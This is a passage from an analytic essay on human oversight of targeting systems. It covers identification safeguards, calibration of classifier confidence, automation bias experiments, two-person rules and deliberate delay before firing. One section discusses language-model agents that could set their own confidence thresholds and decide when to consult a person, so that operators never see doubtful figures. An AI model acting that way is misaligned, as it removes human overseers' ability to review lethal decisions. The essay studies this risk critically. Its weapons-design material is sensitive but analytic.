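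An identification prompt tells the operator to collect a particular piece of evidence before firing, such as a new IFF reply or an answer from the carrier. Unlike an "Are you sure?" box, it gives her something new to consider. On the Gettysburg, "Ask the carrier whether all aircraft have landed" would have tested the belief that mattered most. But collecting evidence takes time. During a ten-second call, a missile flying at 800 metres a second covers 8 kilometres, and the crew may lose the chance of a second shot. If each interceptor independently has an 80 percent chance of hitting, losing the second shot raises the share of threats missed from 4 percent to 20 percent. The software could skip the prompt when time is short, but then it would also skip it for a jet it had misclassified as a fast missile.

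Showing sensor health takes almost no time. The screen could show when the IFF last worked and keep any fault warning up through a change of watch. An ordinary self-test may miss messages stuck in software, so it is better to query a friendly aircraft whose position the ship already knows, such as its own helicopter, and sound an alarm if the reply does not reach the operator's screen. With this safeguard, operators will miss some threats, because an operator who knows the IFF is unreliable will hold fire on more silent tracks. In the raid in the table, when 60 percent of friendly replies are missing, 63 percent of the silent tracks are enemies.

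A display can also show conflicting evidence instead of a single label. For Flight 655, it would have shown the civil code and the aircraft's climb next to the military code, along with the distance each reply came from. For the Gettysburg, it could have kept the history of a lost track, with a note such as "Possibly the F/A-18 that answered Mode 5 six minutes ago." The risk is that the display would attach the jets' history to a missile following them home. The operator also needs time to read the evidence, and an enemy can plant some of it.

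### Safeguards that restrict firing

An "unknown" category does little unless the rules say how to treat unknown tracks; the Gettysburg had the category and still fired. The rules might require a crew to hold fire on an unknown track until it comes within 20 kilometres or shows some positive sign of being a missile. That gives a friendly aircraft more time to identify itself, but it also lets a real missile get that close before anyone shoots, which leaves fewer chances to hit it.

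Protected flight corridors are lanes in which crews presume that aircraft are friendly or civilian if they keep to a set height and speed. A lane 10 degrees wide covers less than 3 percent of the directions around a ship, so it adds little risk if missiles are equally likely to come from any direction. It could add much more if an enemy has watched jets land and sends missiles down the same lane. Frequent changes to the lane reduce that risk but make a tired pilot or a new watch more likely to make a mistake. Flight 655 was within an established civil airway, which shows that a corridor doesn't protect an aircraft if the ship's crew doesn't connect the aircraft's track with it.

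A firing inhibit physically or electronically blocks the launch. According to Eyer, the Gettysburg already had one, because its missile system queries the target before every shot and will not fire if it gets a positive Mode 5 reply. If he is right, the inhibit failed because the reply did not get through. The inhibit allows the shot when no reply arrives, so any IFF fault removes the protection. It blocks shots at few real threats, mainly those that fly so close to a friendly aircraft that the software attaches the friendly aircraft's reply to them.

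The opposite design blocks a launch until there is positive evidence that the target is hostile. It would still protect friendly aircraft when the IFF fails, but it would also stop a ship under attack from firing at a real missile that its sensors could not classify, which is hard to accept. A compromise is to base the rule on whether the IFF is working. While regular checks on known friends succeed, only a positive reply blocks a launch. When the checks fail, the launcher also requires evidence from a second source, such as the target's emissions or word from the carrier, unless the object is so close that waiting would rule out a shot.

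## Showing operators how sure the machine is

Evidence about a target increasingly comes with a numerical score. Recognition software on a drone, for example, might draw a box around a vehicle and label it "tank, 90%". How much the operator should trust that label depends on what the number measures, and "90%" can mean quite different things.

### What "90 percent" can mean

The confidence number shown to an operator may be the classifier's raw score. A typical classifier has a fixed list of classes and divides 100 percent among them according to how well the image matches each. A score of 90 percent for "tank" means that tank received 90 percent of that total, which does not guarantee that nine out of ten such labels are right.

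If the software's probabilities are calibrated, about 90 percent of the vehicles it marks "tank, 90%" are tanks. Engineers usually calibrate them by comparing the software's raw scores with the correct answers for a set of test images, then rescaling the scores until they match the share of answers it got right.

General reliability is the share of all the software's labels that are correct, so the figure is the same for a clear image taken at noon and a blurred one taken at dusk. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that operators who know only this figure have trouble deciding whether to follow the software's advice in a particular case.

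Unfamiliar objects need a separate warning. If a classifier can choose only among tanks, trucks and cars, and it sees a combine harvester, the scores still have to add up to 100, so "tank" may well get 90. Current target classifiers perform poorly on objects their training did not cover, according to *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). Engineers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Software can estimate it, for example by measuring how far an image lies from anything in the training set, and then either withhold the label or mark it as doubtful.

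### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its labels that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Say the software marks 600 images at 90 percent and gets 480 right, and marks 400 at 60 percent and gets 260 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

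A low average calibration error can be misleading for a weapon, because the average can hide large errors in small bins. If only 2 percent of predictions are "hostile" at 95 percent confidence, and half of those are wrong, they add just 0.009 to the error, although they are the predictions most likely to get someone killed. Well-calibrated predictions can also be useless. Software that marked every object "2 percent likely to be a target" would be perfectly calibrated wherever 2 percent of objects are targets, but it wouldn't help the operator distinguish targets from other objects. Testers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the object was a target, 0 if not). It penalizes vague predictions as well as overconfident ones.

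A machine is calibrated for a particular setting. Dust, snow or new camouflage can change the images so that a score of 90 no longer corresponds to 90 percent accuracy. Calibration can also fail when the images look the same but the mix of objects has changed. If engineers calibrated the software on a test set in which half the objects were targets, a score of 80 percent means the evidence favours "target" by four to one. Where only 2 percent of objects are targets, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the combined odds are 4 to 49 and the probability that the object is a target is about 7.5 percent.

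Engineers can correct for this if they know the new proportion, and they can recalibrate for new terrain if they have labelled examples from it, but in a war they often have neither. An army may also learn the true identity of only the objects it attacks, so the data omit the ones it passed over.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose a machine finds 95 percent of valid targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else, in an area where 2 percent of objects are valid targets. Out of 10,000 objects, 200 are targets, and the machine flags 190 of them along with 490 of the other 9,800. Only 190 of its 680 alerts, or 28 percent, are correct.

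A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this machine as 95 percent accurate, since it handles 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. An operator who applies the 95 percent to an alert on her screen is wrong by a factor of more than three. The machine's silence, in contrast, is excellent evidence. Of the 9,320 objects it doesn't flag, 10 are targets. With the machine unchanged, the value of an alert depends on where the operator uses it:

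| Share of objects that are valid targets | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which measures of a detector's reliability people can use. Sixty university students steered a simulated swarm of drones while checking its photographs for a threatening person, with help from an imperfect detector. One group saw the detector's overall success rate. Another saw its predictive values, meaning how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it did not. A third saw its hit rate and correct rejection rate, meaning how often it gave an alert when a threat was present and how often it gave none when a threat was absent. To work out from those two rates how likely an alert was to be right, the third group would have had to do the calculation above in their heads,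 without being told how common threats were.

The students who saw hit rates did worst overall. They left the steering task to check photographs that the detector had correctly left unflagged, and their steering suffered. When the less reliable of the two detectors did not flag a photograph, it was right 92 percent of the time. Students who saw predictive values accepted this result without checking in 84 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for those who saw hit rates.

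This is less encouraging for weapons than it sounds. The type of number made no significant difference to how accurately the students detected threats, or to how often they reported a threat based only on the detector's alert, which is the behaviour closest to firing on an alert. Du and colleagues also treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of acceptance, so an operator whose detector is right 92 percent of the time when it stays silent should check 8 percent of silences. But if the silences all look alike, she can't know which 8 percent to check, and the number worth checking depends on how much harm a miss would do.

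The screen should still show the predictive value for alerts, because the operator needs to know how likely an alert is to be real. A count such as "about 3 in 10 alerts like this are real" is probably easier to understand than a percentage. But someone has to supply the local share of targets to calculate this value. If an intelligence officer enters 10 percent when the true share is 2 percent, the screen will show 68 percent instead of 28, so it should also show the assumed share next to the result.

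### Experiments with imperfect aids

The best-known experiments on combat identification used an infantry version of IFF, in which a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on the other person's helmet. If no reply comes back, the aid displays "unknown". According to Du and colleagues, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told half their participants how often "unknown" meant an enemy. Those participants adjusted their trust and reliance better than the others, though better-adjusted reliance does not necessarily mean fewer wrong shots.

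Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared ways of displaying the number. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh, which scatters the proportions over a patch, and placed it either with the identification or apart from it. The mesh and the combined display each helped people rely on the aid more appropriately and tell friend from foe better. The result for the combined display makes sense, since a separate gauge is one more thing to look at while aiming.

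In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described later work on automatic target detection. Participants detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. But those who had learned about the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Warning people about a machine's bias to help them correct for it may therefore lead them to adopt the bias themselves.

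McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that updated a system's confidence as conditions changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network advising them on ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others had a display showing its current confidence and how that had changed over time. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the network's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

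This is the strongest result in favour of live confidence displays, and it comes from professionals doing a realistic job. But part of the benefit seems to have come from reversing bad decisions. A pilot who treats the wrong part of the aircraft for ice can feel that it isn't helping and try something else, whereas a missile crew learns of its mistake too late to correct it. The result therefore applies better to a loitering munition with a working wave-off than to an interceptor.

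Soldiers in the experiment by Gardony and colleagues had less time. In virtual reality, 36 active-duty soldiers watched figures walk towards them and classified each as friend or enemy by its camouflage. The analysis included 29 of the soldiers. A box surrounded each figure. In two of the three conditions, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the estimated threat from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), updated ten times a second. The soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average.

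Neither display reduced errors overall. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. When the camouflage was clear and the figure started 75 metres away, about 18 percent of their "enemy" answers were wrong, against 38 percent of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, that caution disappeared, and the error rates were 33 and 37 percent. The estimates are rough and their margins of error overlap, but the rise in wrong "enemy" answers is worrying because each one means a shot at a friend. The experimenters interpret the rise as greater trust in the display when the target is hard to see. They had programmed the threat estimate to become more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers relied on it most when it was least accurate.

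People also respond to uninformative claims about a machine's quality. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that 41 people looking for targets were more willing to comply with an aid that had high stated confidence and an "expert" label. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft, then offered advice from an AI or a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

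The paper describes this as well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were relying on a description of the adviser, which is sensible outside a laboratory only if the description is true. The paper also finds that cadets over-rely on AI less than civilians of the same age do. But the cadets had scored 77 percent in practice, while the civilians had scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers, so the civilians had more reason to take advice.

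### What each format hides

| Format | What it gives the operator | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Fine differences between cases | Whether the figure is calibrated, and for what conditions |
| Verbal band ("probable") | A quick reading | Where the band begins and ends |
| Colour code | A reading at a glance | The same, and colours often already mean friend or enemy |
| Ranked alternatives | The runner-up, such as "truck" behind "tank" | That the right answer may not be on the list |
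| Box on the video | Where to look | How sure the label is, and anything the software missed |
| Explanation | What influenced the label | Whether that influence was a good reason |

General design guidance doesn't settle which format to use. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) suggests verbal categories or a ranking for most purposes, and numbers where people expect statistics. It also advises against showing results when confidence is low, which is reasonable for a photo album but dangerous for a weapon. If the software rates a vehicle 70 percent "truck" and 25 percent "ambulance", the operator most needs to see the ambulance rating.

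Confidence percentages often change behaviour less than designers hope. A 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, found that they had only a limited effect on how much people relied on a model when people also knew its overall accuracy. Graphics do not always work either. Du and colleagues cite a sonar study in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not seem to help people separate targets from noise.

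Verbal bands and colours also create sharp boundaries that are not in the evidence. If the boundary is at 80 percent, objects at 79 and 81 percent look different, while objects at 81 and 99 percent look the same. If the operator may fire only on "probable" targets, whoever set the boundary has made part of her decision. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two designs for showing uncertain identities on a tactical map, one with labels and the other with dots that reveal more when the user hovers over them. Hiding detail until the operator hovers reduces clutter, but she has to doubt a symbol before she thinks of checking it.

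Explanations are meant to show why the software chose a label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes a mock-up of a periscope screen on which the confidence scores for "military" and "civilian" are both too low to settle on either label, and a warning prompts the user to help. A heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result, then shows that a harpoon wrongly raised the "military" score, so an operator who recognizes the harpoon can discount it.

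That example is the designers' illustration, not a test, and it shows the case where an explanation helps most, when the machine's reason is visibly bad. A heatmap over a tank's turret looks convincing whether the tank is real or an inflatable decoy, because the decoy has a turret too. A reassuring explanation of a wrong answer can then increase trust without making the decision more accurate. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The same review found that the most effective designs made users verify the output themselves.

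### When a confidence figure preserves judgment

The usual argument for confidence displays is that operators who can see how sure the software is will accept its correct labels and question its wrong ones, so the decision remains theirs. Whether this happens depends partly on the operator and partly on whether the confidence figure is calibrated for current conditions, which is hard to guarantee in war.

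Operators have to understand the confidence figure they are shown. Du and colleagues made their students calculate the numbers themselves until they got them right, but few military courses are likely to match that standard. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a comparison of interface features for high-stakes decisions, showing confidence levels improved performance significantly, yet one user said, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level." Asking operators whether a display makes them feel surer is a poor way to test it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), planners became less confident in their decisions when forecasts included uncertainty, but their confidence had no significant relation to their performance.

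The operator also needs time to act on the confidence figure. If it is 60 percent, she should look for more evidence. In the 17 seconds available at the airfield console, or the three that Gardony's soldiers took, she may only be able to compare it with a threshold. If a wrongful shot is seven times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold for firing is seven in eight, or 87.5 percent. Software can make that comparison faster and will never misread the number. So if the figure is perfectly calibrated and she has no other information, her review adds nothing.

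An operator's judgment makes a difference when she has evidence the machine lacks. Suppose the software gives 80 percent, or odds of four to one, and a separate sensor supplies equally strong evidence for the same conclusion. The odds become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If she only looks again at the blurred video the software used, the figure should stay near 80 percent, because raising it would count the same evidence twice. A source that seems separate may also have passed through the same software. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms mainly in disaster response, points out that what operators see has already been filtered, fused and scored. A display can help by listing the sensors behind each figure, so that she can tell whether a radio call or a second camera adds new evidence.

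### Language models as targeting aids

Language models make it harder to say what a confidence figure means, because designers can get one in several ways. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of getting uncertainty from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that can interpret images, on 500 pictures of targets. Accuracy ranged only from 89 to 93 percent, but the quality of the uncertainty figures varied a great deal. The experimenters chose the method with the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of false confidence, 2.1 percent, because their search stopped as soon as confidence was high enough. A different method had the best calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.047. An operator who saw "90%" on two screens running the same model could be looking at figures that deserve different amounts of trust.

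The experiment used the figure to decide when to stop searching, not to inform an operator, and evidence on how operators use such aids is still missing. *Ethical Considerations* includes a mock-up of a chat-style assistant that helps identify an eligible target while "implicitly considering" the rules of engagement. Its answer covers both what the object is and whether the operator may attack it, so a single confidence figure would not show which was in doubt.

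*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) raises a more basic objection about agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks with other software and sensors. An agent that combines battlefield data can itself set how much confidence is enough and when to consult a person. If it has stored data showing that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time, it may accept a lower confidence and continue, so the operator never sees the doubtful figure. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data for lethal attacks, even if a person approves the final strike, because the choices that explain why one target was hit and not another were made before that approval.

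Davidovic's argument is based on what these agents can do rather than on a fielded system, and she says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril command software she uses as an example, has a language model at its core. Designers could also have ordinary software enforce the threshold, stopping the process and calling the operator whenever confidence falls below 90 percent. Davidovic replies that a language model would still have to interpret such a rule, but that applies only if the rule is an instruction written in English. Separate code can enforce a numerical threshold without the model interpreting it. The code would still depend on the agent for the confidence figure, so testers would have to check the figure's calibration against known targets, and repeat the check whenever the agent's memory or instructions changed.

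## Confirmation steps, two-person rules and deliberate delay

When software pauses for an operator's approval, she usually gives it by pressing a switch or clicking a box. Designers often add steps that deliberately make this action slower or harder. Some steps prevent slips, such as hitting "launch" while reaching for "hold". Others prevent unauthorized people from firing, and still others aim to improve the decision itself.

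A step that works for one of these purposes may do nothing for the others. A cover over the launch button prevents accidental presses, but a saboteur can lift it. A key stops the saboteur but still lets an authorized officer fire on an airliner by mistake. A one-minute pause gives the officer time to reconsider but doesn't stop a saboteur, who can wait.

### Guarded switches and arming sequences

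A guarded switch sits under a hinged cover, so an elbow can't press it by accident. In an arm-then-fire sequence, one control makes the weapon ready and another fires it. On a typical fighter aircraft, the trigger won't release a weapon until the pilot has turned on a master arm switch.

Both designs work because an accident would have to produce two different movements in the right order. Two taps in the same place on a touchscreen protect much less, since an operator who double-taps out of habit makes both. Practice can also turn two movements into one routine that the operator performs without thinking.

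Neither design helps when the operator intends every movement. During an exercise in October 1992, the American aircraft carrier Saratoga fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, killing five of the destroyer's crew. Officers had ordered a surprise drill, but some of the missile team didn't know it was one. When an operator used the phrase "arm and tune", the supervising officers did not realize that it meant preparing live missiles. The team armed the missiles and fired them, as the sequence required. A second switch would not have alerted the supervising officers, but a clear "live missiles armed" signal in front of them might have.

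### Nuclear two-person control

The strictest procedural safeguards apply to nuclear weapons, mainly to prevent unauthorized use. American rules require at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other, so a guard who doesn't understand the task doesn't count as the second person.

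In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches.

The system also divides what a launch requires between the president and the crew. The president can order a launch but has no physical access to the missiles. The crew has that access but needs codes to unlock the missiles, which arrive with the order. The officers check that the order is genuine by comparing it with sealed codes from a safe with two locks, one for each officer.

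None of these steps checks whether the decision to fire is wise. The president can make that decision alone, and the crew checks only whether the order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. That was harsh, but it fits the purpose of the system, because an enemy might doubt the threat of retaliation if each crew could reconsider the order.

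With conventional weapons, by contrast, the problem can be a mistaken shot by a crew that is authorized to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had that authority, so keys and codes would not have saved the aircraft. A battery with 17 seconds to respond also can't wait for a code from the capital. Codes make more sense on a loitering munition that an enemy might capture, because the soldier can enter one before the mission, when there is more time.

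### What a second reviewer adds

Asking a second person to review a target looks like two-person control, but its purpose is to catch mistakes. How many it catches depends on whether the two people make the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of bad targets, meaning objects that someone has proposed for attack and nobody should attack. If $m$ is the share each reviewer misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both miss a share

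$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

| Correlation between errors | Bad targets that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

The second reviewer's job is to catch the bad targets that the first reviewer missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, she catches only 45 percent of those, even though she still catches 90 percent of all bad targets.

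A shared screen can produce that correlation by itself. Suppose it misrepresents one in 19 bad targets so convincingly that no reviewer would object, and each of two reviewers independently misses 5 percent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 percent of all bad targets, and together they miss 5.5 percent. Adding a third reviewer at the same screen would cut that only to 5.3 percent, while correcting the screen would cut it to 0.25 percent with just two reviewers. As with reports from neighbouring Patriot batteries, a second opinion is worth most when it draws on a different source.

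Reviewers can also copy each other, even when they have separate screens. If the second reviewer hears the first say "hostile" before she looks, her errors will tend to match the first reviewer's.

Adding a second reviewer also makes it more likely that a real threat will be wrongly rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of real threats and either can veto the shot, together they reject 19 percent when their errors are independent and 14.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

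### Evidence on pairs and double-checks

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with individuals in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They had 144 students operate a simplified flight simulation, 48 alone and the rest in 48 pairs. An automated aid announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events, and six of its instructions contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

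In Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, students followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions and missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling the students they had to verify. Students trained about these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions than those given normal training (2.59 against 3.84), but the training didn't help them notice unannounced events.

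The experiment was a weak test of two-person approval. Only the first student could press the buttons, and could do so without the second's consent. The second student had multiplication problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, and both students looked at the same display. In a parallel simulation, two-person crews of professional pilots made similar errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

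One reason a second reviewer helps less than expected is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In the experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of checking an automated system, and expected only the team's result to count, made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined result was no better than one person's. If the first reviewer in the example catches 90 percent of bad targets alone and sharing the task cuts that by a quarter, she catches 67.5 percent and misses 32.5 percent. Two such reviewers would jointly miss 10.6 percent even if their errors were independent, slightly more than the 10 percent she would miss alone.

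In the same experiments, people in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person. A console could record each reviewer's answer separately to make such feedback possible, but telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel accountable in a simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but that finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

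A single operator who approves a machine's proposal is also a second reviewer and may loaf in the same way. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes a test in which people looked for defects in circuit boards. On the five occasions the researchers compared, people who worked with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

Evidence from real workplaces is not much more encouraging. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Hospitals have also relied on double-checks for medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses in one set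 of observations carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

In contrast, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, linked double-checking to lower odds that a medication error was harmful. The audit compared only errors that had already happened, so it provides little evidence of how many errors double-checking prevented, and hospitals that double-check may differ in other ways.

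Keeping the two checks separate seems to matter. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. If the same is true for weapons, a second person will be better at confirming that the coordinates on two screens agree than at judging whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

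### Warnings that people stop noticing

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further after that. People habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing.

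Less brain activity need not mean worse decisions, so a later study also measured behaviour. It combined a five-day laboratory experiment with a three-week field study (BYU Marriott, *Paying Attention to Notifications*). In the field study, participants chose and evaluated three phone apps a day for 15 days, and each choice brought up a list of permissions, some of them alarming, such as permission to sell their browsing data (Medical Xpress, 2018). Participants heeded the warnings less over the three weeks, but the decline was slower when the warnings changed in appearance. In the laboratory, attention partly recovered overnight.

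These were phone and computer users with little to lose, and an operator may take a launch warning more seriously. But she may see far more than three a day. Changing the appearance of a warning is riskier on a weapon, because an operator under fire needs to find the hold button in its usual place. The wording and colour of the warning could vary while the controls stay in place. Showing fewer warnings would avoid much of the problem.

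### Making people think before they see advice

If an operator sees the machine's answer first, she may look only for reasons to agree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of preventing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. They received advice from a simulated AI that recognized the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

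| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to click, choose first or wait followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who didn't, and they were right more often. They still did much worse than people with no AI. Performance over all the questions barely changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on those fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent.

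For a weapon, that tradeoff could be worthwhile if following wrong advice kills civilians and rejecting right advice only means missing a chance to attack. In air defence, rejecting right advice can let a missile through. The experiment found no significant differences among the three methods, so it doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. People rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so operators' preferences are a poor guide to which version to buy.

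People who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't both improved at finding the right ingredient. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, only those who enjoy such work improved significantly when the AI was wrong. Trained soldiers facing much higher stakes may respond differently from people earning $2.50 for a 15-minute task.

Asking people to choose first is the easiest method to adapt to a weapon. The operator labels the track before the software's label appears, and the console then flags any disagreement. Asking her for a reason could help similarly if she has to name the evidence, for example "climbing, civil code, in the air corridor". If the console instead offers a list with "hostile profile" already selected, the step only adds a click.

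A pause with no required task is useful if the operator can use it to do something, such as pan the camera across a yard next to the target. A false "processing" message would be a bad way to impose the pause, because an operator who discovers that it is false may stop believing important messages.

### Delay under attack and ways round it

Some air-defence crews don't have time for confirmation steps, two-person rules or deliberate delays. Suppose 20 attack drones are 3 kilometres from a base and flying towards it at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 60 seconds. An operator who takes four seconds to approve each shot can deal with 15 of them. If a second person takes another four seconds to confirm each shot before the operator moves on, the pair can deal with only seven, and 13 drones get through.

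The Cipher Brief makes this objection in its article on Ukraine, whose Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. The article argues that requiring individual approval during a mass attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting the machine fire under rules set beforehand. This is hard to dispute for drones over a base with no friendly aircraft nearby. The operator can still make one decision about the whole raid, limited by area and time.

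Approval can also become a formality. According to the same article, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. If two people each spent five minutes on every one, they would need 2,000 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 50 people. Fewer reviewers would be needed in practice, because only targets that someone proposes to attack need that much care. For targets that stay put, rubber-stamping therefore depends partly on how many reviewers an army is willing to pay for.

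Operators and commanders who find friction annoying may also bypass it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that commanders who feared delay once set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros. The Air Force denied ever using such a code. Evidence from ordinary drivers is less disputed. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla sent two million cars a software update with stronger alerts, but drivers could still ignore the safety features. In April 2024, regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

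### Friction that varies with risk

One reply to these objections is to vary the friction with the time available, the risk to civilians and any conflict in the evidence. The Cipher Brief proposes something similar for whole missions. Militaries would state where people fit into each type of mission and why, and would reserve individual human approval for slow decisions with high stakes. Within a single weapon, the rule might look like this:

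| Situation | Time | Friction before firing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast missile, no friendly aircraft in the area | 17 seconds | One guarded switch |
| Drone raid on a base | 60 seconds for 20 drones | One approval for the raid, within a set area and time |
| Track at airliner speed in a civil corridor, no IFF reply | 100 seconds | The operator labels it before seeing the software's label, and a neighbouring unit checks it |
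| Parked truck beside houses | Hours | An independent reviewer who hasn't heard the first conclusion, with written reasons from both |

This answers much of the objection about delay. Operators should also take longer to get used to the heavier steps, because they appear less often. But the rule depends on the information used to set the level of friction. As with identification prompts, if that information were the console's own labels, an aircraft mislabelled as a missile would get the least scrutiny. Measured speed, distance, air corridors and flight plans are safer guides, though even they would have given the Tornado little protection, since it was descending towards the battery and the battery's crew had about a minute.

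Operators may also start to treat the absence of extra checks or delays as reassurance. In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18 of the same six. An operator used to extra checks on doubtful targets might similarly relax when none appear, even if the software has failed to detect the problem.

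When there is time, reviewers could carry out the full check on a random sample of targets that seem routine. This would show how often the software overlooks a conflict and give each reviewer feedback on her own work. Planting false targets would provide more practice, but it should be done in a simulator, because the Saratoga's crew showed what can happen when people at a live console don't know they are in a drill. If an enemy sent missiles down a civil corridor, the console would need to drop the slower checks as soon as the measured speed ruled out an airliner.

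## Designating a target and handing guidance to the weapon

A growing number of weapons guide themselves to the target after an operator confirms it, so her decision has to remain right until impact.

### Designation, lock-on and terminal guidance

Designation means specifying what the weapon should attack. An operator can designate a truck by putting a cursor on it in the video, pointing a laser at it or entering its coordinates. If the truck drives off, a weapon that has locked on to it will follow it, but a weapon flying to coordinates will hit the place where the truck was.

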